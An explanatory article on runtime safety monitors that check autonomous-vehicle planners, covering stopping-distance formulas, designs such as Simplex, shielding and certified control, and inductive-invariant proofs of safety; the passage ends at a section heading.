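# Runtime safety monitors for autonomous driving planners, and how their guarantees are proved by induction

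## The planner, the control cycle and the distance needed to stop

A runtime safety monitor for a self-driving car sits between the planner, the software that plans the car's motion, and the parts that carry the motion out. It checks each proposed motion against a fixed condition just before the car would execute it, and either lets it through or substitutes a safe action, called the fallback, which is usually braking to a stop. Engineers build monitors because they can prove very little about modern planners, which are often large neural networks, but much more about a short program that only accepts or rejects motions. The car itself is called the ego vehicle.

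### One cycle of a driving system

Suppose the ego vehicle is following a van on a country road. Its cameras, radar and laser scanners record the scene. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects, here a van 40 metres ahead moving at 15 metres per second. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a motion for the ego vehicle. In most current systems this is a trajectory, a series of positions with a time attached to each. A controller calculates the steering angle, throttle and brake pressure that will keep the car on that trajectory, and the actuators apply them. By then new sensor readings have arrived, and the cycle repeats.

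*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) reduces the control cycle to three stages: sense, plan and act. The paper, written at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for safe distances between cars. It also distinguishes functional safety, which concerns broken hardware and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns a car in perfect working order that makes a bad decision, such as pulling out in front of a lorry. Monitors for planners address nominal safety.

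A cycle is one round of sensing, planning, checking and moving, and it lasts Δt. Real systems overlap the stages, but proofs usually treat each cycle as a separate step. In the model from *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022), a car chooses how to change its speed, drives on that choice for all of Δt, and only then reports its new position and speed and chooses again. This simplification still captures what matters most for safety, that the car keeps moving between decisions. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a Δt of a tenth of a second, it covers three metres before anything can correct a mistake.

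### Learned planners

Programmers once wrote planners by hand, as rules and cost functions, and some still do. A learned planner is a neural network trained on data, most often recordings of human driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (August 2026), describes a field that increasingly trains perception, prediction and planning together, with the final driving behaviour as the goal. Some early networks of this kind went straight from camera image to steering angle, but most newer ones output a trajectory for a separate controller to follow. A trajectory is much easier to monitor than a steering command, because a program can compare it with the road edge and the positions of other cars before the vehicle moves.

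A known weakness of imitation is that the training data mostly cover situations that good drivers get into. Once the car drifts half a metre off the line a human would have taken, the network faces scenes that are rare in its data. Its next output is likely to be a little worse, and the errors can compound until the car leaves the road or hits something. Developers counter this by adding artificially disturbed examples to the training data, training in simulators and rewarding safe outcomes. According to Guan and colleagues, these methods have produced better benchmark results but few guarantees, and formal verification of such planners lags far behind testing.

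The obstacle is partly the size of the network's input. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) point out in *Safety in Autonomous Driving* that a single camera gives a network an input space with millions of dimensions, and that nobody can define mathematically which images contain a pedestrian. Without a precise statement of what the network should do, it cannot be proved correct.

### What mileage can and cannot show

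Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated that the obvious alternative, driving the car and counting the crashes, would take 30 billion miles. They put the chance of a fatal accident in one hour of human driving at about 10⁻⁶, and argued that the public would accept machines only at a rate a thousand times lower, 10⁻⁹ per hour. They based this target, which is a judgement, on aviation standards and the fatality rate of air bags. The distance assumes an average speed of 30 miles per hour and 10⁹ hours of driving, the time needed to expect even one death at the target rate.

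A car could drive even 30 billion miles without causing a fatal accident by luck. If a system causes a fatal accident with probability p in each hour, the chance that it causes none in 1/p hours is (1 − p)^(1/p). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this is at least e⁻², or about 14%. For very small p it is close to e⁻¹, so a car exactly at the limit would have about a 37% chance of a clean record. To rule out such luck with confidence C, a fleet must drive −ln(1 − C)/λ miles without a failure, where λ is the failure rate per mile that the developer wants to exclude. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses this formula with an extra safety factor of 2 and arrives at 844 million miles for a car twice as safe as its human baseline. At 95% confidence, −ln(1 − C) is about 3, which raises the required distance from 30 billion miles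 to 90 billion.

The same factor helps to reconcile two published figures that look incompatible. To show that a car is merely as safe as a human driver, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask for 30 million miles, while Kalra and Paddock ask for 275 million in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. Smith (2018) quotes RAND's calculation in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a system-safety mailing list. It found that 275 million failure-free miles would show, at 95% confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover them. The RAND figure is about nine times larger, with roughly a factor of three due to the confidence level and another three because 10⁻⁶ per hour is a generous rounding of the human death rate. The American road-safety regulator's latest estimate, in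 NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 30 mph. The 10⁻⁹ target is therefore about 300 times better than current American driving, rather than 1,000 times. The 30 billion miles needed, which would take RAND's 100 cars nearly 1,400 years to drive, do not change because they follow from the target alone.

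Other estimates of the required mileage differ because they concern different claims. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists estimates of 5 billion miles from both RAND, for showing a 20% improvement on human drivers, and Volvo, for showing a 50% improvement. It criticizes all such models, including Mobileye's, for using a Gaussian distribution when crashes are few. That criticism does not apply to the argument above, which does not require a Gaussian distribution.

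Since 2017, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven far enough to compare its safety record with that of human drivers. It counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, just under 1% of 30 billion. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or roughly 180 crashes against an expected 1,020, a gap too large to be explained by chance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study, covering about 50 million miles, that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

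Waymo reports a 95% reduction in its most severe category, which combines deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate, human drivers would cause two to three deaths on average in 271 million miles, with about a 6% chance of causing none. Even a record of no deaths would therefore be only weak evidence that the fleet is safer than average drivers, and almost no evidence that it meets a target of one death in 30 billion miles. The evidence also comes exclusively from pre-mapped urban roads, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note.

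Evidence from test miles also applies only to the version of the software that drove them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if a developer changes one line of the planner, the mileage count must restart from zero, since nobody can know that the change introduced no new failure. This standard is harsh. Developers do carry confidence over from one version to the next, often with good reason, but they need engineering judgement as well as the old mileage to justify it.

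Simulation makes it easy to accumulate miles, but the simulator itself must be validated. A simulator could predict one planner's accident rate perfectly and still be wrong about a new planner. The new planner might make an odd manoeuvre once in a hundred million hours that confuses nearby human drivers. If the simulator's designers never modelled how people react to that manoeuvre, the simulator will miss the resulting accidents. To trust it at the 10⁻⁹ level, the developer would need about as much real-world evidence as the simulator was supposed to replace.

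### The distance needed to stop

Most of the proofs in this field rest on one short formula. Let a car travel at speed v, and let its brakes take off b metres per second of speed every second. It stops after v/b seconds. Its speed falls in a straight line from v to zero, so its average speed on the way is v/2, and the distance it covers is

B(v) = (v/2) × (v/b) = v²/2b.

The table gives the results for b = 6 m/s², a firm stop on dry asphalt, and for the gentler 3.4 m/s² that Bozga and Sifakis use in an example.

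| Speed | Time to stop at 6 m/s² | B(v) at 6 m/s² | B(v) at 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.7 s | 8.3 m | 14.7 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 3.3 s | 33.3 m | 58.8 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 5.0 s | 75 m | 132.4 m |

The formula v²/2b gives the stopping distance for a car with speed v and constant deceleration b, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. It covers only the distance travelled after the brakes take effect, so a model must account separately for any delay before that. Real brakes only approximate constant deceleration. Bozga and Sifakis state their main theorem for any function B that gives a car's minimum stopping distance, and use v²/2b only when they construct a particular way of choosing speeds.

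Because the car commits itself for a whole cycle, a check has to ask whether it could still stop after the coming cycle, and the answer depends on what it does in the meantime. Take a car at 20 m/s with b = 6 m/s² and a rather long Δt of half a second:

- If it brakes, it travels 9.25 m and slows to 17 m/s, from which it needs another 24.1 m. The total is 33.3 m.
- If it holds its speed, it travels 10 m and still needs 33.3 m, for a total of 43.3 m.
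- If it accelerates at 2.5 m/s², it travels 10.3 m, reaches 21.25 m/s and then needs 37.6 m, for a total of 47.9 m.

With 45 metres of clear road, the car may hold its speed for one more cycle but may not accelerate. Bozga and Sifakis's cars use this comparison to set their speed, applying the highest acceleration that still leaves room to stop.

The total for braking equals B(20) exactly, and this is no accident of the numbers. For any speed high enough that the car does not stop within the cycle,

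vΔt − bΔt²/2 + (v − bΔt)²/2b = v²/2b.

As a car brakes, the distance it still needs to stop shrinks by exactly the distance it travels. A car that has room to stop now, and brakes, will therefore still have room to stop one cycle later, and arguments by induction depend on this.

### Safety and progress

Having room to stop is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A finite recording can refute it by showing a collision. A progress property, which computer scientists usually call a liveness property, requires that something good eventually happens, for example that a car waiting at a junction gets across. No finite recording can refute this, because a car that has waited ten minutes might go in the eleventh.

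Safety and progress need separate proofs, because the easiest way to guarantee safety is to give up progress. A monitor that rejected every proposal would keep the ego vehicle parked, so it would never drive into anyone. Bozga and Sifakis acknowledge directly after their safety theorem that it does not rule out a traffic jam in which no car has space to move. They add further conditions and prove that "there is always a vehicle whose speed is positive". This guarantee is weak, because it would hold even if one car kept moving while all the others waited forever.

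### Proving the small part

The field's central idea is to prove a small component around the planner and leave the planner itself unproved. The planner may be a neural network, a hand-written program or a mixture, and it may change every week. Each cycle it proposes a motion, and the monitor allows the motion only if the car will still be able to reach safety afterwards, normally by stopping in road that it knows to be clear. Otherwise, the car executes the fallback. If the check is correct and the fallback works, no planner output can cause a crash of the kind the proof covers, so the proof doesn't depend on how the planner works. Guan and colleagues describe the same arrangement for learned planners, in which the network proposes candidate motions and an assurance layer tests each one. Bozga and Sifakis likewise ignore the inside of a car's controller and consider only how the speed it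 chooses relates to the clear road it is given. Their follow-up, *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), extends this simplification to traffic as a whole. If every car has its own stretch of road and no two stretches overlap, it is enough to show that each car drives safely within its own.

A proof also avoids the problem of mileage. It covers every situation its assumptions allow, including those no test fleet has encountered, and it remains valid when the planner is updated.

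Such a proof, however, applies only to a model. In Bozga and Sifakis's model, a road network is a graph whose edges are curves of known length, and a car is a short list of quantities that includes its position, speed and intended route. They prove that if all the modelled cars and the program that coordinates them follow certain rules, the cars stay in separate stretches of road. The model does not include ice or sensors that miss objects.

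Fremont and colleagues warn that verification is meaningful only if the model is faithful to the real system. They had earlier measured the difference in one case, simulating more than 1,000 variations of a scene in which a pedestrian hesitates while crossing in front of a self-driving car. They found several dozen safety violations, then repeated selected cases on a test track with a real car and a robotic dummy. The simulations were a good guide to which cases were dangerous, and one track run ended in a collision, but the real car's paths differed significantly from the simulated ones. Such differences can make a guarantee fail even when the proof is correct. For example, a monitor that assumes b = 6 m/s² will accept a speed of 20 m/s with 40 metres of clear road ahead, but if the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3.4 m/s², it needs 58.8 metres to stop.

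## Ways to place a monitor between planner and vehicle

Every monitored driving system has an untrusted planner, a check that each of the planner's proposals must pass, and a fallback that takes over when a proposal fails. The safety argument assumes nothing about the planner, so it holds even if the planner chooses trajectories at random.

Designs differ mainly in what the monitor does after rejecting the planner's output. It may switch to a simpler controller, choose another of the planner's actions, or repair the rejected trajectory. A monitor may also require the planner to supply evidence that each motion is safe, and reject any motion without it.

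### Checking one cycle ahead

In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 m/s with 45 metres of clear road could stop in time, but not after accelerating for half a second. A monitor that tested only the present state would allow that acceleration. At the next decision, the fallback would brake as hard as possible, but the car would still hit the obstacle at about 6 m/s.

The monitor therefore has to test the state in which the proposed motion will leave the car. For a car with speed v, a proposed acceleration a and D metres of clear road, the condition is

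vΔt + aΔt²/2 + B(v + aΔt) ≤ D.

If a proposed motion fails the monitor's test, the car brakes. It has room to brake because the motion it just completed passed the same test one cycle earlier. The first cycle needs a separate argument, but a parked car easily meets the condition.

A monitor cannot keep a car safe just by rejecting a command, because the car may still be travelling at 20 m/s. In *Planning to Stop*, Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026) state that withholding a new command from an indoor robot preserves safety only if the robot already has a valid way to stop. Hard braking in a straight line may not be a valid way to stop on a bend or in a junction, so some monitors keep a complete, verified stopping trajectory in reserve.

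### Switching to a simpler controller

The oldest of these designs is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. It runs two controllers side by side. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally has control, and a high-assurance controller, built conservatively and carefully, is ready to take over. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777's main flight controller is complex, and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within limits that suited the 747.

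The designer of a Simplex system defines two sets of states. The safe region contains the states in which nothing bad has happened. The recovery region is smaller, and contains only the states from which the high-assurance controller can always keep the system safe. At 20 m/s with 30 metres of clear road, a car is still in the safe region because it has not hit anything. It has left the recovery region, though, because it needs 33.3 metres to stop. A monitor that waited for the car to leave the safe region would switch too late, so the switch has to happen at the edge of the recovery region. With a fixed cycle, the logic is:

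1. Both controllers compute a command from the same information.
2. The monitor predicts the car's state at the end of the cycle under the high-performance controller's command.
3. If that state is in the recovery region, the monitor passes the command on.
4. If not, it passes on the high-assurance controller's command instead.
5. The high-performance controller regains control once the car is back in the recovery region, often after a minimum delay that stops the two from alternating rapidly.

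Most of the work goes into calculating the recovery region. The formula for B(v) is enough when the fallback only brakes in a straight line, but the calculation is much harder when the fallback also steers around other traffic. An error in the calculation invalidates the guarantee.

Jackson and colleagues object to Simplex for cars for a different reason. They argue that it protects against the wrong component. The controller may well be the hardest part of an aircraft to trust, but in a self-driving car, perception is more complicated and error-prone than control. A standard Simplex design has only one perception system, so if that system misses a pedestrian, both controllers will drive on.

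### Choosing another of the planner's actions

Shielding interferes less with the planner. In its best-known form, which Alshiekh and colleagues published in 2018, it restricts a system that learns by trial and error to actions that a precomputed model shows to be safe:

1. Before the car drives, a program works through a finite model of the car and its surroundings. It marks every state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, whatever the modelled road users do.
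2. In each cycle, the planner ranks the actions open to it.
3. The shield removes every action that could lead to an unmarked state.
4. The car executes the highest-ranked action that remains.

In the example with 45 metres of clear road, the car could brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The shield would remove acceleration and leave the planner to choose between the other two. The method needs no separate fallback controller, since a marked state always has at least one permitted action. In a variant, the planner submits a single action, and the shield replaces it only if it is unsafe.

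The weakness of a shield is the size of its model. A program that records a car's position to the nearest metre along a 100-metre road, and its speed to the nearest metre per second up to 30, has about 3,000 states to consider. Two cars have 9 million joint states and three have 27 billion. Shields therefore suit small or heavily simplified situations. A monitor can apply the same selection rule to a handful of candidate trajectories from a neural network, as Guan and colleagues describe, but there is no guarantee that any candidate will pass, so such a monitor again needs a fallback.

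### Repairing the trajectory

Emergency braking is a poor response to many faults, such as a plan to stop slightly beyond the line at a red light. In *REDriver*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) built a monitor that instead alters the planned trajectory as little as it can. They added it to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and used it to enforce Chinese traffic laws.

They wrote each law in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. A formula in this language yields a score as well as a verdict. Under a speed limit of 90 km/h, a plan that peaks at 85 km/h scores 5, and a score of zero or less means a violation. REDriver then works as follows:

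1. It combines the planned trajectory with the predicted movements of other road users and the predicted traffic lights, and computes the score.
2. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the trajectory goes to the controller unchanged.
3. Otherwise, REDriver finds the earliest point in the plan at which the score falls to the threshold. It then calculates which of the quantities under the car's control, such as speed or position, has most effect on the score there.
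4. It changes that one quantity, and halves the change if it was so large that the score fell.
5. It checks the commands that the controller produces from the repaired trajectory, and corrects simple ones such as the fog lights.

In one worked example, a car is due to be 8.15 metres short of the stop line after six seconds, and the light is about to turn red. The score at that point is 6.15 and the threshold is 10, so REDriver moves the planned position back by 7.7 metres, which raises the score to 13.85. It leaves the rest of the plan unchanged, so the next waypoint, two seconds later, is still 0.75 metres past the line. To reach it, the car would have to cover 16.6 metres in two seconds after covering only 3.3 in the previous two. Sun and colleagues treat the planner and controller as black boxes and do not model how position and speed depend on each other. Their method relies on Apollo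 replanning constantly, so that later cycles can repair any remaining problems.

The proof shows only that every repair raises the score, not that the score ends up above zero. It also assumes that the sensor data are accurate.

In simulation, the repairs often worked. Sun and colleagues ran 100 trials in each of three junction scenarios, chosen because Apollo tended to break the traffic-light law in them. Apollo alone obeyed the law in 40, 18 and 45 runs. With the best threshold for each junction, REDriver raised these figures to 99, 96 and 55. The third junction had heavy traffic, and Apollo sometimes issued an emergency stop command there, which overrides any trajectory. At the other two, Apollo usually broke the law by hesitating at a green light, so much of the improvement came from making the car go. These results are good evidence that repair can make a planner follow rules, but little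 evidence that it prevents collisions. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 cut the second junction's result from 96 to 35, because REDriver began to alter plans that needed no repair. Checking and repairing a plan took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12.

### Demanding a certificate

A monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a car cannot do all three. A simple monitor that braked whenever a tenth of its laser readings were close would fail to brake for a motorcycle filling less than a tenth of the view, and it might brake on an empty road in heavy snow. A monitor that could tell snow from motorcycles would need complex perception software, which nobody knows how to verify.

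Their design, certified control, exploits the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as anyone who has solved a sudoku knows. The planner's side of the system does the difficult interpretation and then has to justify the result to the monitor. Their main example uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever reflects each pulse:

1. The planner's software picks out the lidar points that show the road ahead to be clear, and omits those it takes for snowflakes.
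2. It sends the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, the selected points and the distance within which it claims there is no obstacle. The sensor has signed its readings digitally, so the planner can select points but cannot invent them.
3. The monitor checks that every point is at least the stopping distance away, that the points extend to the edges of the lane, and that the gaps between neighbouring points are small enough.
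4. If all three checks succeed, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the monitor blocks it or substitutes a safer one.

The check works because a laser pulse that returns from far away must have had a clear path. An obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps would have blocked at least one of the selected pulses. The planner cannot hide such an obstacle by leaving out the points that hit it, because the monitor would detect the resulting hole.

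Jackson and colleagues tried this on a model car at one-tenth scale, using confetti as snow. When they set the filter properly, the monitor accepted certificates that left out the confetti. They deliberately broke the planner's software so that it also filtered out plastic cables, which represented fallen branches. The monitor found the holes and rejected the certificate. The monitor took 32 lines of code, while the software that produced the certificates took 2,162, even without any machine learning.

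The code was small enough to make verification practical. A hand proof showed that it performs the specified checks. Z3, an automatic theorem prover, then confirmed that, for arrays of up to 100 points, a certificate that passes these checks rules out any sufficiently large obstacle within the stopping distance.

The property Jackson and colleagues proved is narrower than "the road is safe". A tall, thin pole can fit between the points. The monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so it would stop the car for either. Each certificate describes the road at one moment, so it does not account for an oncoming car that is just beyond the stopping distance and closing fast. Jackson and colleagues suggest that certificates could include the rules of RSS to handle moving traffic. A bug in the planner can also prevent it from producing a valid certificate when the road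 is clear, and the car will then stop unnecessarily.

### What the guarantee has to trust

Even if the planner can fail in any way at all, four things must still work:

- **The check.** Its mathematics must be right and its code must implement the mathematics. Jackson and colleagues shortened the list of things to trust by requiring the planner to sort the lidar points, so that the monitor would not depend on the programming language's own sorting function.
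- **The fallback.** It must succeed from every state that the check approves. If it is a whole controller, as in Simplex, somebody has to verify that controller.
- **The inputs.** Most monitors take their list of nearby objects from the same perception software as the planner. Certified control trusts the lidar unit, but not the software that interprets its readings. Zheng and colleagues require that any error in the robot's picture of occupied space be on the side of caution, and that the picture stay valid until the robot has stopped.
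- **The actuators.** The brakes and steering, with the low-level software that operates them, must respond as strongly and as quickly as the model assumes.

The planner must also be unable to bypass the monitor or disrupt it, for instance by taking up all the computer's processing time. So designers usually run the monitor in isolation, often on a separate chip.

### A certified supervisor for an uncertified planner

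The car industry has another reason to separate the planner from the monitor, which comes from its safety standard. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, assigns each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. A large neural network cannot realistically meet level D, because the standard is written for software whose behaviour engineers can trace to explicit requirements.

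Under ASIL decomposition, the standard lets a developer divide one safety requirement between independent components, not all of which need the full rating. The planner can then remain uncertified if an independent supervisor, developed to the required level, intercepts its unsafe outputs. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) trace this use of a supervisor to earlier work on autonomous racing cars and describe it as a cheaper alternative to duplicating all the software.

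The rating shows that engineers developed the supervisor with the care needed to avoid faults, but not that the condition the supervisor enforces is strong enough to prevent crashes. A supervisor could meet level D and still permit following distances that are too short.

Moller and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, noticed another gap. Most supervisors examine the content of each trajectory and ignore its timing. If the planner's computer crashes, no new trajectory arrives, so the supervisor has nothing to reject, and the car continues on an increasingly outdated plan. At 30 m/s it covers 30 metres for every second of silence. They therefore added a time limit:

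1. The supervisor waits for a trajectory, but no longer than a maximum time T.
2. If none arrives, it assumes a fault and issues a negative verdict.
3. If one does arrive, it checks that the car could physically follow it, by comparing its accelerations, curvature and turning rates with the vehicle's limits.
4. It publishes its verdict, so that other components can start the fallback if necessary.

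The curvature check, for example, requires that the path's curvature never exceed tan(δ)/L, where δ is the largest steering angle and L is the distance between the axles. With δ at 35° and L at 2.8 metres, the tightest permitted turn has a radius of 4 metres. As a guide to how fast the response must be, Moller and colleagues cite a limit of 100 milliseconds from safety benchmarks for automated vehicles. Human drivers take 700 to 1,500 milliseconds to respond.

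In one test, the supervisor ran on a small automotive processor, separate from the planner's computer. It took 1.10 milliseconds per trajectory on average and never more than 1.20. On a fast desktop machine, it averaged 0.17 milliseconds but took as long as 1.53. The small processor is the better choice because the worst case matters more than the average for a safety deadline. Some delays remained in the messages between the two computers, particularly under heavy load.

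As of July 2025, this was an early prototype. It had no collision check, so it would have approved a smooth trajectory into a parked lorry. The fallback and the full logic of the time limit were also unfinished, and all tests used recorded trajectories. Even a complete version would receive its list of objects and predictions from the planner's side of the system, so it would share any mistakes in them. Moller and colleagues have shown that a supervisor can run fast enough, but they have not proved that it makes a car safe.

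### Monitors around today's learned planners

Companies that drive with large neural networks also describe independent checks around them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories from its generative model. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the reason is that even the best and largest AI models still hallucinate. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" when a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision.

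Waymo also calls this layer "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning, so it is not the short, provable program that the designs above aim for. A second system can still catch many of the first one's errors, but Jackson and colleagues caution that a diverse second implementation adds less confidence than people often assume. Waymo does not explain what the car does after a rejection.

The chip company NVIDIA supplies driving software to carmakers, starting with the Mercedes-Benz CLA. In January 2026, NVIDIA described this software as an end-to-end AI system running alongside a "classical safety stack" built on Halos, its safety platform. According to Tech Defused, a policy and safety evaluator selects which of the two is active at any moment. That would make the design a form of Simplex, although Tech Defused doesn't give the switching condition. Constellation Research's *A look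 at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* also lists the evaluator among the system's parts. The system in the CLA is driver assistance, so a human remains the final fallback.

NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* likewise pairs the Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks for driverless taxis. In June 2026, NVIDIA said that it places rule-based functions, such as automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning, around AI models, and that the underlying operating system complies with ASIL D. That rating applies to the platform the checks run on. Emergency braking is weaker than the monitors described above because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, it may start too late to prevent a collision.

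Neither company's descriptions include a proof or enough detail for an outsider to attempt one. Of the car systems in this section, only certified control has a proof that acceptance rules out a defined physical danger.

Researchers have begun to test monitors on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and text and produce driving motions. One of these models, Alpamayo 1.5, writes a short explanation before each trajectory. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) used a second AI model to judge whether the explanation and trajectory agree. They first examined 150 examples by hand and found 50 of the explanations unreliable, mostly because they relied on things the cameras did not show. Of the other 100 examples, 26 had trajectories that did not match the explanation, and 7 of those were unsafe. Only 2 of the 74 matching trajectories were unsafe. A mismatch is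 therefore a useful warning sign, but a trajectory can match its explanation and still be dangerous. Yu and colleagues also report frequent false alarms, and do not present the check as a complete safety monitor.

In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex monitor around LMDrive, an older model of the same type, and tested it in the CARLA driving simulator. The monitor was designed to switch to a fallback controller if the model headed the wrong way before a junction or applied the throttle without moving. The fallback was CARLA's rule-based driver, which had a detailed map and the true position of every road user. No real car has such information, so even a successful result would have overstated how well the design could work on a road.

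Li and colleagues found no violation of either condition in 96 logged runs, so the monitor never switched to the fallback, even though the model covered less than half of the route distance on average. The conditions did not include distance to other vehicles, so a model that was about to hit one would not have triggered the fallback. The wrapper around the monitor still affected the driving because it limited steering and throttle at every moment. Li and colleagues blame these limits for a drop in the driving score from 40.45 to 35.74 when they combined the monitor with a richer text description of the scene. They argue that the description prompted sharper evasive steering, which the limits then restricted. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the test without the limits, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores overlap slightly. A cruder monitor, which braked whenever it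 predicted a collision within two seconds, lowered the model's score from 32.49 to 22.02, largely because of false alarms. Li and colleagues describe their Simplex monitor as a heuristic filter and claim no formal guarantee for it.

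## The safety contract and the inductive invariant

Before proving anything about a monitored car, engineers write an assume-guarantee contract that states exactly what the car must do and what it may assume. They then prove that the car meets the contract in every cycle by finding an inductive invariant, a condition that stays true after any permitted cycle if it was true before. The simplest case is one car on a straight road that ends at a wall.

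### A contract for one car and a wall

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where A is what a component may assume about its surroundings and G is what it must guarantee when A holds. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, call a component a valid implementation if it satisfies "A implies G", and call surroundings that satisfy A a valid environment. If the surroundings violate A, the component meets the contract whatever it does, so a contract with a very strong assumption is easy to fulfil but of little use.

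In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) describe a component by its variables, a formula Init for its possible starting states, and a formula Next for its possible steps from one state to another. The component fulfils a contract if, after every state in which the assumption A is false has been removed, the guarantee G is true in every state the component can still reach.

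Let the car begin a cycle at speed v with a gap of g metres to the wall. During the cycle it travels δ metres, and at the end its speed is v'. The contract for one cycle is:

- Assume that v ≥ 0 and B(v) ≤ g.
- Guarantee that v' ≥ 0, δ ≥ 0 and δ + B(v') ≤ g.

Bozga and Sifakis use these inequalities for each of their cars, replacing the wall with the end of that car's clear road. The inequalities depend on the implicit assumptions that the wall does not move, that the measured gap is no larger than the real one, and that the brakes deliver at least b.

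Part of the assumption is that the car begins the cycle with enough room to stop. Nothing outside the car can guarantee this, so the proof must show that the previous cycle left the car enough room.

### Three conditions for an invariant

Let P be the property to protect, here that the car has not hit the wall. A condition Inv is an inductive invariant for P if it meets three requirements:

1. It holds initially: Init implies Inv.
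2. It implies safety: Inv implies P.
3. Every permitted cycle preserves it: Inv and Next together imply Inv', where the prime means that the condition applies to the values after the step.

If all three are true, Inv holds at the start, so it holds after one cycle, then after two, and so on. P holds whenever Inv does. The proof examines only one cycle, starting from an arbitrary state that satisfies Inv, but it covers a drive of any length.

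The condition g > 0, or "no collision now", holds initially and implies safety, but it fails the third requirement. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 40 metres from the wall, with b = 6 m/s², satisfies g > 0. It would also pass a check that looked one second ahead at constant speed, because it would still be 10 metres from the wall. But it needs 75 metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully at once, it reaches the wall after about 1.6 seconds, still travelling at 20.5 m/s (74 km/h). If it first holds its speed for the second that the check allowed, g > 0 still holds, but no action in the next cycle can preserve it, because even full braking would carry the car 27 metres in a second.

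A one-second look-ahead works at low speed. If we ignore the length of the cycle, a car that would not reach the wall within a second has a gap of more than v × 1 s. It needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, which is no more than v × 1 s at speeds up to 2b × 1 s, or 12 m/s. Trials in a car park would therefore never reveal the fault.

A condition can fail the third requirement even when no crash is possible. Suppose a car's controller always keeps enough room to stop. The gap g then stays positive forever, but g > 0 alone is not enough to prove this. The proof must cover every state that satisfies the formula, reachable or not, and g > 0 also allows a gap of 10 metres at 30 m/s, which this car never enters. The usual remedy is to strengthen the condition until it excludes the states that break the proof, which here means adding a constraint that involves speed.

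### Room to stop

The stronger condition is v ≥ 0 and g ≥ B(v). The monitor admits a proposed action only if δ + B(v') ≤ g, and otherwise it applies the brakes fully. The three requirements then go as follows:

1. A parked car has v = 0 and B(0) = 0, so the condition holds initially for any gap.
2. B(v) is never negative, so g ≥ B(v) implies g ≥ 0, and the car has not passed the wall. A designer who does not want it to stop with its bumper touching can subtract a margin from the gap.
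3. After the cycle, the new gap is g' = g − δ. The monitor has checked that δ + B(v') ≤ g, which rearranges to B(v') ≤ g − δ = g'. The condition therefore holds again.

The third step takes one line because the monitor checks the invariant itself on the state at the end of the coming cycle. The same method works for other invariants. The monitor predicts the next state, tests the invariant there, and rejects the action if the test fails.

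The remaining step is to prove that whenever the monitor rejects a proposal, some other action passes. In the wall example, full braking always passes, because the car needs a total distance of B(v) to stop and the invariant guarantees that B(v) ≤ g. If the car is still moving when the cycle ends, the distance it has travelled plus the distance it still needs to stop equals B(v), by the identity derived earlier for constant braking. If it stops during the cycle, it has travelled B(v) and needs no more distance.

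Bozga and Sifakis handle a car that stops within the cycle differently, and less well. Their rule for choosing speeds has the car come to rest at the end of its clear road. With their example values (a one-second cycle, braking at 3.4 m/s² and acceleration of up to 2.5 m/s²), a car at 3 m/s with 4 metres clear would have to travel those 4 metres and stop within one second. It could travel at most about 1.7 metres if it had to be at rest by then. They remark that constant acceleration cannot handle this case. Their numbers satisfy the contract, so the proof holds, but a real controller should simply brake.

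### Between checks

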